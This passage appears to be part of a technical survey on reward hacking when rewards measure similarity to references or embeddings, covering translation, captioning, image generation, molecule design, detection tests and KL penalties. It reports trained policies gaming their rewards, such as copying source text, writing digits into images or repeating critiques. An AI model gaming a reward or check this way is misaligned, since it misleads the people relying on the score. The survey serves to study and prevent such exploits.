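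Metrics that work without a reference are easier to exploit. *Breeding Machine Translations* found this for COMET, and Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found examples in two newer metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-24. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few reference translations, so they had to score each output against the source alone. When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, MetricX gave a Korean translation −2.36 and an English paraphrase −3.08, on a scale from −25 to 0 where 0 is best. In some language directions, models trained on such rewards learned to repeat the source sentence, because a copy keeps the meaning and the score did not require a change of language.

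Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two ways. A language detector gives any output in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. For other outputs, the program links source words to output words with similar embeddings and computes precision, recall and F1 from the links, which penalises both omissions and additions. A copied source word matches itself perfectly, so the program also has to find and mask copied passages. A model trained with the repaired reward outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open model of the same size, by a large margin across 1,414 language directions.

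### Captions written for CLIP

An older example shows how much a similarity score can leave out. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho and colleagues (2022) wanted more detailed captions than the human references, which often mention only the most obvious objects. They trained a captioning model on the references, then continued training it with CLIPScore as the reward.

The captions became more specific but were no longer grammatical sentences. One began by describing rows of planes outside a foggy terminal and ended in "terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIPScore rose from 0.758 to 0.860, while CIDEr, which measures overlap with the reference captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2. Cho and colleagues point out that CLIP was trained to match captions with images, not to model language. A list of relevant words may match an image as well as a sentence does.

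They repaired the reward by adding a score for grammar. A program damaged the reference captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and a small network learned to tell the originals from the damaged versions using CLIP's text embedding. They fine-tuned the text encoder at the same time so that the embedding would carry information about grammar. The new reward was twice the CLIPScore plus the network's estimate of the probability that the caption was grammatical.

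| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Correct image retrieved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CLIPScore reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore and CIDEr | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

The last column shows how often a search with the caption ranked the right image first. The rate for human captions was 29.5%, but the search used a CLIP model, so it favours captions written for CLIP. The human evaluation is better evidence. People preferred captions from the grammar-corrected reward to those from a CIDEr reward in 51.0% of comparisons, and preferred the CIDEr captions in 30.8%. They also preferred captions from the grammar-corrected reward to the supervised model's, but by a narrower margin of 49.0% to 41.8%.

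The grammar score is in effect a frozen discriminator, and it worked because Cho and colleagues already knew which errors to include in its training data. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) later confirmed that models trained on CLIPScore or a related metric do best on that metric, so a high score on the training reward is weak evidence that the captions are good.

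### Long answers

For open-ended questions, the trouble is often that similarity to one reference says little about quality. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared four rewards on about 29,500 prompts, using GRPO and two small Qwen2.5 models. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the reference, allowing gaps. PrefBERT is a small network that reads both texts and predicts a quality rating, which it learned from 19,000 rated examples. The fourth reward was a general reward model that sees no reference. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5:

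| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| General reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Training on either ROUGE-L or BERTScore made the models worse, as judged by GPT-4. The larger models trained on these rewards tended to write generic text. For example, when asked to sort three AI technologies into categories, they defined each one instead. During the larger model's training, the reward rose by only 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore, and Li and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak for the model to learn much from it.

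The smaller model's steep decline may be partly due to the references, many of which are casual Reddit answers. Fine-tuning directly on the references did about as much damage as rewarding BERTScore. On the Reddit questions, the smaller model's rating fell from 3.61 to 2.18 with fine-tuning and to 2.34 with BERTScore. Some of the loss may therefore come from successfully imitating answers that GPT-4 rates poorly, which a better encoder would not fix.

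PrefBERT did better because it learned to predict quality as well as to compare texts. In a blind evaluation by four of the researchers, the larger model scored between 3.5 and 3.6 on each of the three datasets when trained with PrefBERT, and between 2.95 and 3.3 when trained with BERTScore. GPT-4's high marks for the policy trained with the general reward model were misleading, because its answers averaged 710 words and the human raters disliked the padding. The PrefBERT policy's answers averaged 258 words, though 81% of them used structured formatting, up from 29% before training. Raters found this easier to read, but longer training could exaggerate a surface feature like this.

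Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, found a clearer case of a training signal that produced no improvement. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from the internal state of a language model that had read it. The model wrote eight reconstructions of each text, and preference training used the one with the highest BERTScore as the preferred example and the one with the lowest as the rejected example. Average BERTScore did not rise (0.424 before, 0.423 after), so this was not reward hacking. A judge's scores also fell slightly, from 0.254 to 0.247 for recovering the gist and from 0.335 to 0.332 for recovering details.

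Training on the judge's gist score instead raised gist to 0.363 and details to 0.422, while BERTScore fell to 0.348. The comparison favours this model because the same judge supplied both the reward and the final gist and details scores. Still, BERTScore fell as the model recovered more information, so someone choosing between models by BERTScore alone would have rejected the better one.

### Critiques that multiply

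The choice between precision and recall matters even when a language model compares the texts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. It rewarded them for picking correctly and for writing critiques similar to a human's. To measure similarity, a separate language model extracted the arguments from both critiques and matched them. The score had the same structure as BERTScore but didn't use embeddings.

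They began with recall, which had been the most accurate measure in a test on 49 hand-labelled critiques, agreeing with the labels 94% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching. During training, the policy learned to write too many criticisms, because each one was another chance to match the human's. The reward rose while benchmark results got worse. The accuracy test could not have revealed this, because it used critiques from models that had never been optimised for recall.

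F1 stopped the policy from producing many different criticisms, but after longer training it began to repeat identical ones. This may be because repeating a correct point can raise F1. Suppose the human made one point, and the policy's critique contains that point and three wrong ones. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. If the policy states the correct point ten times and the matcher counts every copy, precision becomes 10/13 and F1 rises to 0.87. In the final design, the policy earned the bonus whenever F1 exceeded 0.5, so repetition alone could earn it. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

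### When similarity is good enough

Similarity rewards remain attractive because they need little compute. An encoder processes each output once and generates no text. In Wang and colleagues' runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, scoring took 113 seconds per training step when a language model compared the critiques, and 2 seconds when a program only checked the final choice. Running the scoring in parallel with other work hid much of that delay, but the developer still had to pay for the calls to the outside model.

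Embedding similarity also works better as a reward for short answers than for long ones. If the reference is a name or a single sentence, it covers most of what a good answer could say, and the policy has little room for padding. A correct answer can score close to the maximum, well above any generic text. But the encoder must still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and changing a number or adding "not" may barely change the embedding.

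A similarity score can also be one part of a larger reward. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to watch a film clip, describe the scene, reason about it and reply in character. BERTScore compared the reply with the reference line, and CLIP compared the description with frames from the clip. Two other rewards covered the output format and whether the description and reasoning made the reference line more probable. A judge's average rating rose from 69.17 to 73.13 out of 100, but only to 72.44 without the CLIP reward.

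The balance between the rewards may matter a good deal. Raising BERTScore's weight from 1.0 to 1.2, while the other three weights stayed at 1.0, lowered the rating for staying in character from 70.54 to 67.29, and the other ratings fell too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra weight pushed the policy towards surface similarity to the reference line. Such a large drop from a small change in weight could also be chance variation between training runs.

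## What encoders fail to register

An embedding contains far less information than the input it describes. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and Inception, an image classifier often used as an encoder, reduces them to 2,048. To a first approximation, then, there are at least 194,560 independent ways to alter the pixels slightly without changing the embedding. Most of these changes are harmless, because people would not notice them either. The encoder's training task determines which differences the embedding keeps. Inception learned to sort photographs into classes, and *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) points out that such a classifier can ignore any feature that doesn't help with classification.

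Encoder failures cause two problems for a similarity reward, blind spots and false matches. A blind spot is a difference that matters to people but barely changes the embedding, such as an added or missing "not" or a wrong date. The policy loses almost no reward for this kind of error, so training does little to remove it. A false match is an input that is unlike the encoder's training data but still has an embedding close to the target's. It can score higher than any good output, so training pushes the policy towards it.

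### Negation and shared wording

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, a sentence encoder. Two affirmative versions of a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars differed by two words and had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Changing "may be available" to "may not be available" gave a similarity of 0.98. Suppose the original sentence is the reference and a policy writes the other two. GRPO's normalisation then gives the affirmative version −1 and the contradiction +1, so training makes the contradiction more likely.

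Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a production check meant to detect rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. The check flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, none of which scored below 0.83. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

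Changed quantities and weakened requirements were harder to detect than negations. On two sets of examples, Frias measured how often a broken instruction scored lower than a faithful rewrite, where 50% is chance. The figures were 43% and 44% for negations, 16% and 7% for changed quantities, and 0% and 13% for weakening "must" to "should".

Encoders can miss a reversed instruction because cosine similarity depends heavily on shared wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a full paraphrase shared about 6%. When Frias compared these two groups using nine encoder configurations on two tasks, every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase in 13 of the 18 tests.

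Current encoders register some reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two strongest configurations gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of pairings. The production system's encoder performed at about chance level. But installing one of the stronger encoders in the production check didn't help, because the rewrites it judged still varied in wording. A policy's outputs vary in the same way. The evidence is limited because the matched test had only 80 pairs, all short instructions that one model had generated.

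Encoders can also fail to register who did what to whom. An encoder that averaged fixed word vectors would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same embedding. Modern encoders use context, so the embeddings differ, but possibly not by much. Frias cites PAWS, a 2019 dataset of sentence pairs with scrambled words, which showed that models confuse such pairs until they train on them.

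An encoder processes each text separately, so the embedding must already contain any detail that a later comparison might need. A cross-encoder reads both texts together and can compare them word by word. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) tested 20 models and found that those using separate embeddings handled negation poorly, except for Sentence-T5. Nearly all the cross-encoders did well, as did models that keep one vector per token and match the vectors afterwards. BERTScore works somewhat like these last models, but they were trained for retrieval. Cross-encoders can still fail. The one Frias tried scored 0.83 on one set of examples but 0.53, close to chance, on a set written separately.

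### Numbers and names in translation

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found a way to expose a metric's blind spots without training a policy. A translation model wrote a set $C$ of 100 candidate translations of each sentence $x$. They then chose the candidate most similar, on average, to the whole set:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{h \in C}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h').$$

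Here $u$ is the metric's score for candidate $h$ with another candidate, $h'$, as the reference. If the metric doesn't penalize some kind of error, that error should become more common in the chosen translations.

COMET can miss wrong numbers and names when it is used to choose translations between English and German. Translations chosen with a 2020 version of COMET got 7.2% of numbers wrong, and those chosen with a 2021 version got 16.6% wrong. The figures were 4.4% for BLEU and 4.6% for chrF++, which compare the text directly. One translation chosen with COMET changed the year a musician left a band from 1970 to 1980. Names were also misspelled, with "Tebboune" becoming "Tebboene".

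Researchers measured how much the metric penalizes such errors by damaging correct translations. From German to English, replacing a number lowered the score from the metric's 2020 version by 0.064 on average, replacing a name by 0.122, and replacing an ordinary noun by 0.320. Two correct human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111. A wrong year therefore lowered the score less than an ordinary difference in wording, and a policy could more than make up for the loss by phrasing the rest of the sentence well.

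Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 damaged translations with lowered scores to the 640,000 original examples. On German-to-English translation, a measure of number accuracy rose from 90.3% to 92.7%, but the translation model's ordinary search, which doesn't use a metric, reached 95.9%. They suspect that the pretrained network inside COMET represents different numbers so similarly that later training can't easily separate them.

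### Negation in image and sound encoders

CLIP's text encoder registers "not", but cosine similarity makes poor use of that information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding the word shifted the text embedding in CLIP-type models by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. Images with and without the named object barely differed along that direction, so the shift had little effect on which images matched the text.

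One proposed correction removes the unwanted concept from the text's embedding. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that this only dilutes the concept. If the request is for a street without cars and the correction removes the "car" direction completely, a car in the picture no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower it either. Subtracting more would penalise cars, but probably also roads and anything else with a similar embedding.

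Audio encoders have the same weakness. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that a description with a negated sound was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase. The encoders also poorly distinguished descriptions that differed only in which sound was negated, such as "rain without thunder" and "thunder without rain". With CLAP, switching the negation to the other sound gave a similarity of 0.70, while replacing a sound gave 0.58. The larger WAVE-7B was even less sensitive to the switch, with a similarity of 0.90.

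CLIP can also do well in training without using word order, because the captions it has to tell apart rarely contain the same words in a different order. This probably helps explain why the ungrammatical captions in Cho and colleagues' experiment scored so well.

Training an encoder on negation may not be enough if the rest of the system stays the same. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tested the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text encoder trained to handle negation, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The encoder was guiding a generator in this test, so it might still be more useful in a reward.

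### One image that matches many captions

The clearest false matches come from Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*. They searched for a single image $x$ that CLIP would match with ten different captions, each the title and artist of a famous painting:

$$\max_x\ \min_k\ \cos\big(g(x), f(c_k)\big),$$

where $g$ and $f$ are CLIP's image and text encoders and $c_k$ is a caption. Maximising the lowest of the ten scores forces the image to match them all.

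The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. An optimised image that looked meaningless to people scored about 0.54 with every title. Another search started from an ordinary picture and changed each colour value by at most 15 on a 0-to-255 scale. The result still looked much like the original but scored at least 0.45 with every title.

Freiberger and colleagues explain this by a gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Even a well-matched photograph and caption reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, because real images occupy a different region from text. An unnatural image can fall between the two regions and score higher than any photograph. Moving the two sets of embeddings closer together supports this explanation, because an image that had outscored 99.9% of real photographs for 25 classes then outscored only 3.2%. However, a new search against the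 adjusted encoder still found an image that outscored 63%.

A policy doesn't need the encoder's gradients to find such images. Freiberger and colleagues also searched the images that Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce, using only the scores. The best one outscored all ten paintings, though by a much smaller margin, with scores of 0.32 to 0.38. The search took 18,000 rounds of about 31 images each and could use decoder inputs that the full generator might never produce. The newer encoders SigLIP and BLIP were also vulnerable.

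### Writing the number instead of drawing the animals

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) report a policy that found an exploit of this kind during training. They wanted Stable Diffusion to follow its prompts more closely, so they had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describe each generated picture. The reward was the BERTScore recall of LLaVA's description, with the prompt as the reference. They describe no separate reward for counting.

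When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the policy learned to write something like the number in the picture. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Writing misspelled words was evidently easier to learn than drawing the right number of animals, and LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the number.

Researchers had already found that words written in a picture could override its objects when CLIP interpreted it. LLaVA's weakness may start in the CLIP encoder through which it receives images. CLIP was trained on web captions, which often repeat the words on a sign or a book cover, so reading helped with its training task. Scoring by recall may also have made the exploit easier, because if LLaVA reported eight turtles and also quoted the writing, its answer could earn credit for the quoted number and would lose none for the extra words.

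Another change was less obviously a failure. When Black and colleagues used prompts about animals doing human activities, the pictures followed the prompts much better but also became more like cartoons. The researchers suggest that the original training images of such scenes were mostly cartoons, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily, in which case the reward was favouring pictures that suited LLaVA.

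Today's generators could probably use the written-number exploit more effectively because they can render characters more accurately. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that one method raised this accuracy from 59% to 92%. The paper counts more than 200 papers on this kind of training since mid-2025 but still describes visual reward models as especially prone to reward hacking.

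### Fréchet distances

Similarity to individual references favours bland averages, and one remedy is to compare whole distributions of embeddings. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does this approximately. It treats the Inception embeddings of real and generated images as two bell-shaped distributions, with means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, and computes

$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

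A lower FID is better. A generator that produced the same image every time would score badly because its covariance would be zero. But FID still depends on which image features Inception detects.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that FID on portraits was most sensitive to areas outside the face, such as those containing a seat belt or a bow tie. This is because Inception, the encoder FID uses, was trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs with no class for people or faces.

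They then lowered FID without changing the generator. They recorded which class Inception gave to each of 50,000 real images, and selected generated images so that every class appeared equally often in both sets. The table shows how much the distance fell when they measured it with four encoders:

| Images | Inception | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | −11.3% | −8.5% | −0.7% | −0.7% |
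| Cats | −10.7% | −8.4% | −1.0% | −1.2% |
| Cars | −8.5% | −3.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Places | −9.3% | −10.5% | −3.2% | −1.1% |
| Dogs | −8.4% | −3.8% | −0.4% | −2.1% |

The smaller changes under SwAV and CLIP suggest that most of the improvement in FID came from Inception's sensitivity to the classes it was trained on, although a set with the right number of bow ties is in one sense closer to the real photographs. Selecting more flexibly from 250,000 generated images lowered FID much further.

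Researchers have since trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance. This had seemed impractical because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved the problem by keeping running averages of the mean and covariance and passing gradients only through the current batch. Their best FID was 0.72, while real photographs outside the reference set scored 1.68, so by this measure the generated images were more realistic than real ones. But people preferred real photographs even to images from the most popular generator in the study, which had an FID of 0.77.

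The training did improve the images at first, so the low FID partly reflected a real gain. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that with further optimisation, between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, the distance measured with Inception fell by 29.4% while the distance measured with CLIP rose by 8.5%. They also froze a generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The pattern left visible artefacts but improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

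### When another encoder helps

Adding a second encoder to a reward helps if it registers errors that the first one misses. The policy is still not penalized for differences that both encoders miss. In the table above, ResNet-50, which was trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs as Inception, registered much of the same false improvement. SwAV and CLIP, which were trained on different tasks, mostly did not register it.

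A larger or newer encoder can miss the same information if its training task still doesn't require it. WAVE-7B handled negation worse than CLAP on several measures, and the 2021 version of COMET chose more wrong numbers than the 2020 version. CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP all accepted false matches, probably because their training tasks were related. However, Freiberger and colleagues optimised separate images for the newer models, so their results don't show that one image could produce false matches in several encoders at once.

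Yang and colleagues provide a direct test of combining encoders. They trained the same generator on Fréchet distances from different encoders, then measured the results with others. A value of 1 means the generated images were as close to the reference set as other real photographs were:

| Encoders used in training | Inception | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
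| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception alone more than halved the generated images' distance from the reference set under Inception but barely changed it under CLIP, which none of these runs used in training. Training on three encoders together gave the best result under CLIP, but the generated images were still almost ten times as far from the reference set as real photographs were. The combination did only slightly better under CLIP than training on SigLIP alone, perhaps because SigLIP and CLIP both learn from images paired with text.

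Gao and colleagues argue that a generator can exploit any fixed set of encoders. They added an encoder that keeps training to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, while the generator trains to reduce it. This encoder could increase the distance merely by making all its features larger, since doubling them quadruples the distance. To prevent this, they rescaled the features so that those of real images always have the same spread. Without this step, FID rose to 10.69.

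For a generator with 131 million parameters, the rescaling lowered the average distance under three encoders left out of training from 8.45 to 6.03. The trainable encoder worked best when it started as a copy of Inception, even though a frozen Inception is easy to exploit. Adding the same copy but keeping it frozen made every measure worse.

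## Detecting and limiting exploitation of a fixed reward

A fixed reward gives an output the same score throughout training, so a builder can test the reward before training a policy on it. Tests will not find every exploit. If Gao and colleagues are right that a generator can exploit any fixed set of encoders, a policy trained for long enough will find an exploit that the tests missed. The builder therefore also has to watch the outputs during training and limit how much the policy can change.

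### Testing the reward before training

Start with a few hundred prompts whose reference outputs played no part in training the scorer. For each prompt, score an honest answer, such as a second person's reply or a faithful paraphrase of the reference, and five kinds of bad answer:

| Bad answer | How to make it | A reward it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Use one text for every prompt | BLEURT, which a hotel review exploited |
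| Copied | Return the prompt, or a training example with one small change | Translation metrics that work without a reference |
| Repeated | Follow a good answer with one phrase, up to the length limit | Average log-likelihood |
| Shuffled | Put the words of a good answer in random order | CLIPScore |
| Negated | Add "not" to a copy of the reference, or change a number in it | Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings |

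A reward is unsuitable if any kind of bad answer scores higher than the honest ones. The honest answers must differ from the reference, because a reference with "not" added scores slightly below the untouched reference, and comparing those two would make a poor reward look sound.

A constant chosen at random will usually lose, even if another would win. The builder can look for a winning constant by scoring 1,000 varied texts against every prompt's reference and keeping the text with the highest average score. This takes little compute with an encoder, which has to process each text only once.

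Near-copies of training data are easy to overlook. In 2019, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* with a program called AddCarbon. It inserts one carbon atom at a random place in the text formula of a training molecule and returns the result if it is valid and absent from the training data. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the work, AddCarbon scored 1.000 for validity, 0.999 for uniqueness and 1.000 for novelty on GuacaMol, a standard benchmark. It scored 0.871 on a measure that compares distributions of embeddings, much as FID does for images. The best trained generator, a network that writes formulas one character at a time, scored 0.913, and the next best scored 0.863.

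The benchmark gave exact copies a novelty score of zero, but AddCarbon passed because the novelty check looked only for exact matches. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that build biological AI tools, measures uniqueness and novelty separately because a repetitive generator can have high validity. But it also counts any molecule missing from the training collection as novel, so AddCarbon would pass. A better check measures each output's similarity to its nearest training example and compares the result with the same measurement on real examples kept out of training.

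If a reward fails a test, adding a filter may be enough to fix it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) recommends adding basic chemical constraints to the reward, such as validity, acceptable property ranges and a ban on undesirable substructures. In translation, a language detector served as the filter. Negation errors are harder to filter and usually require a different scorer or a separate fact check.

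The builder can also preview the effect of optimisation by sampling many answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples per problem. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. By reading the top-scoring answers at each sample size, a builder can see what the reward favours without any training. But the best-of-512 distribution has a KL divergence of at most about 5.2 nats from the starting model. A long training run can go further and reach outputs that the starting model would almost never write.

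### Calibrating a second evaluator

Scoring outputs during training with a second evaluator that doesn't supply the reward can reveal errors in the one that does. Renz and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule would act on a biological target. The first was trained on half the data and supplied the reward. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. Across three targets and three kinds of generator, the reward rose faster than the scores from the other two classifiers, and the third classifier's score sometimes fell. The gap was larger for the third classifier, which suggests that more of the exploited errors came from the training examples than from the random seed.

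Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, pointed out that the classifiers might have disagreed from the start. They tested the classifiers on molecules kept out of training, including close variants of those molecules. For one target, even the molecules with the highest reward scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the classifier trained on the other half of the data. The datasets were small, with 667 to 842 molecules each and as few as 40 active ones. Langevin and colleagues used the existing disagreement to calculate the control scores to expect at each level of reward. The control scores during optimisation did not fall below the expected range, so the growing gap between reward and control scores did not establish that the generators had exploited the reward. They may still have done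 so, since many of the molecules were unstable or impossible to make.

A builder should therefore run both evaluators on held-out reference data and on the starting model's outputs, and record the second score that usually accompanies each level of reward. During training, a second score lower than usual for the current reward is a warning sign. Once the reward exceeds any in the held-out data, there is no recorded score to compare against, and people have to judge the outputs.

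The second evaluator should come from a different model family and be trained on different data, unlike Inception and ResNet-50, which shared many errors. If the builder has to train it, the data set aside for that can't also be used for the reward. Langevin and colleagues warn that setting data aside may not be feasible when data are scarce.

### Monitoring the outputs

Each of the following checks misses something that another can catch:

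| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length, and the share of outputs cut off | Padding, loops, early stopping | Exploits that leave length unchanged |
| Repetition within each output | Loops | The same point made in new words |
| Diversity across outputs | Mode collapse, one text for many prompts | Sameness that the measure does not register |
| Similarity to the nearest training example | Copies and near-copies | Borrowed plots or structures |
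| Evaluator from another model family | Errors specific to one scorer | Errors that both scorers share |
| Fresh classifier | Common differences from the reference data | Rare exploits |
| Reading the highest-scoring outputs | Rare exploits with extreme rewards | Errors that barely change the reward |

Length and formatting are crude but useful measures. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies commonly amplify such surface features because they are easier to change than quality. Every measurement should be compared with the reference data, since an average length of 900 tokens is a problem only if the human-written references are much shorter, say 300 tokens. Diversity should be measured in both wording and meaning. Embedding-based scores, which have been used for music and stories, can measure diversity of meaning, but the encoder should differ from the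 one in the reward.

The fresh classifier is trained on half of a set containing equal numbers of reference examples and current outputs, and its accuracy is measured on the other half. An accuracy near 50% means this classifier found no reliable difference. The test is repeated from scratch at intervals, and each result is compared with the accuracy on the starting model's outputs. If accuracy rises, the policy is moving away from the reference data, even if its reward for resembling them is also rising. Repeating the test with formatting removed, or with every text cut to the same length, helps identify the difference.

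The classifier can miss a rare exploit. If 2% of outputs contain something people never write, the best possible accuracy rises by at most one percentage point. Reading a random sample of outputs can miss it too. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes policies that match the starting model almost all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous reward. If one output in 1,000 is like this, a random sample of 100 will contain no examples about 90% of the time. Sorting 10,000 outputs by reward would put roughly ten examples at the top.

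Reading the top outputs also shows problems that none of the scores measure. Many of the best-scoring molecules in Renz and colleagues' experiment contained reactive groups or long chains of atoms that chemists could not synthesise. The builder should also read some random outputs, because a story with a wrong date may get an ordinary reward and so not appear among the top outputs.

### Stopping early and the KL penalty

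The simplest limit is to stop training when independent measures stop improving. Renz and colleagues recommend stopping when the control scores level off. This would have helped with the frozen reward for the image generator FLUX.1-dev, where the checkpoint after 50 steps was better than the one after 400 on both independent measures. Early stopping adds almost no work beyond the evaluations, but it gives up any real improvement that would have come later, and it cannot help with a reward that favours bad outputs from the first step. Choosing the best of many checkpoints also mildly optimises against the second evaluator, so the final comparison needs human readers or a third evaluator.

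A KL penalty lets training continue, but whether it can limit exploitation of errors in the reward depends on how often extreme errors occur. Errors are light-tailed if large values are exponentially rare, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if large values are more common than that. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, such a policy may be no better than the starting model.

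Suppose one in a million of the starting model's outputs mistakenly gets a reward of 1,000. A policy that writes such outputs once in 1,000 tries raises its average reward by about 1, at a KL divergence of 0.006 nats. Now suppose one output in a trillion gets a mistaken reward of a million. Writing it once in a million tries also raises the average by about 1, but the divergence is 0.000013 nats. The same gain therefore takes less divergence when the error is more extreme. But if large rewards were exponentially rare, so that a reward of 1,000 had probability $e^{-1000}$, writing such an output once in 1,000 tries would take a divergence of almost 1 nat.

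Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences that one model scored unusually highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that generating it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Their guarantee that a KL penalty works assumes that errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and they think the second assumption is false in practice.

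Most resemblance rewards cannot have a heavy upper tail. Cosine similarity and a discriminator's probability never exceed 1, and the log-probability of a text never exceeds zero. An exact log-ratio $\log(p/q_0)$ has no upper limit, but its upper tail is light. The average of $p/q_0$ over the starting policy's outputs is at most 1, so the chance that the log-ratio exceeds $x$ is at most $e^{-x}$. A heavy tail is a risk when the reward is a network's raw, unbounded score, which can be far higher than the exact log-ratio on an unfamiliar output.

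Clipping such a score removes the heavy tail but makes outputs above the limit indistinguishable, which matters when the true value is also extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would ignore huge gains and losses. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses a smoother limit. It subtracts a reference response's score from the policy's score and passes the difference through a sigmoid, which gives the reward model's estimated probability that the policy's response is better. The reward rises most steeply when the two scores are equal and flattens as the policy's score exceeds the reference's by more.

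GRPO's rescaling could partly undo this flattening. A hard clip is safer in this respect because scores above the limit become exactly equal and produce no update. The likelihood band described earlier goes further and withholds the reward above its upper bound. A bounded reward can still have an unwanted maximum, and training will move towards it if the KL penalty is weak.

### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

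In a task with many steps, small changes to individual actions can have large consequences. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a simulator in which a policy controls a diabetic patient's insulin and the reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the starting policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states the policy visits would reflect this change.

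The argument assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r$ on the starting policy's states and actions. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the improvements in the two rewards, each in units of its standard deviation under the starting policy. Then

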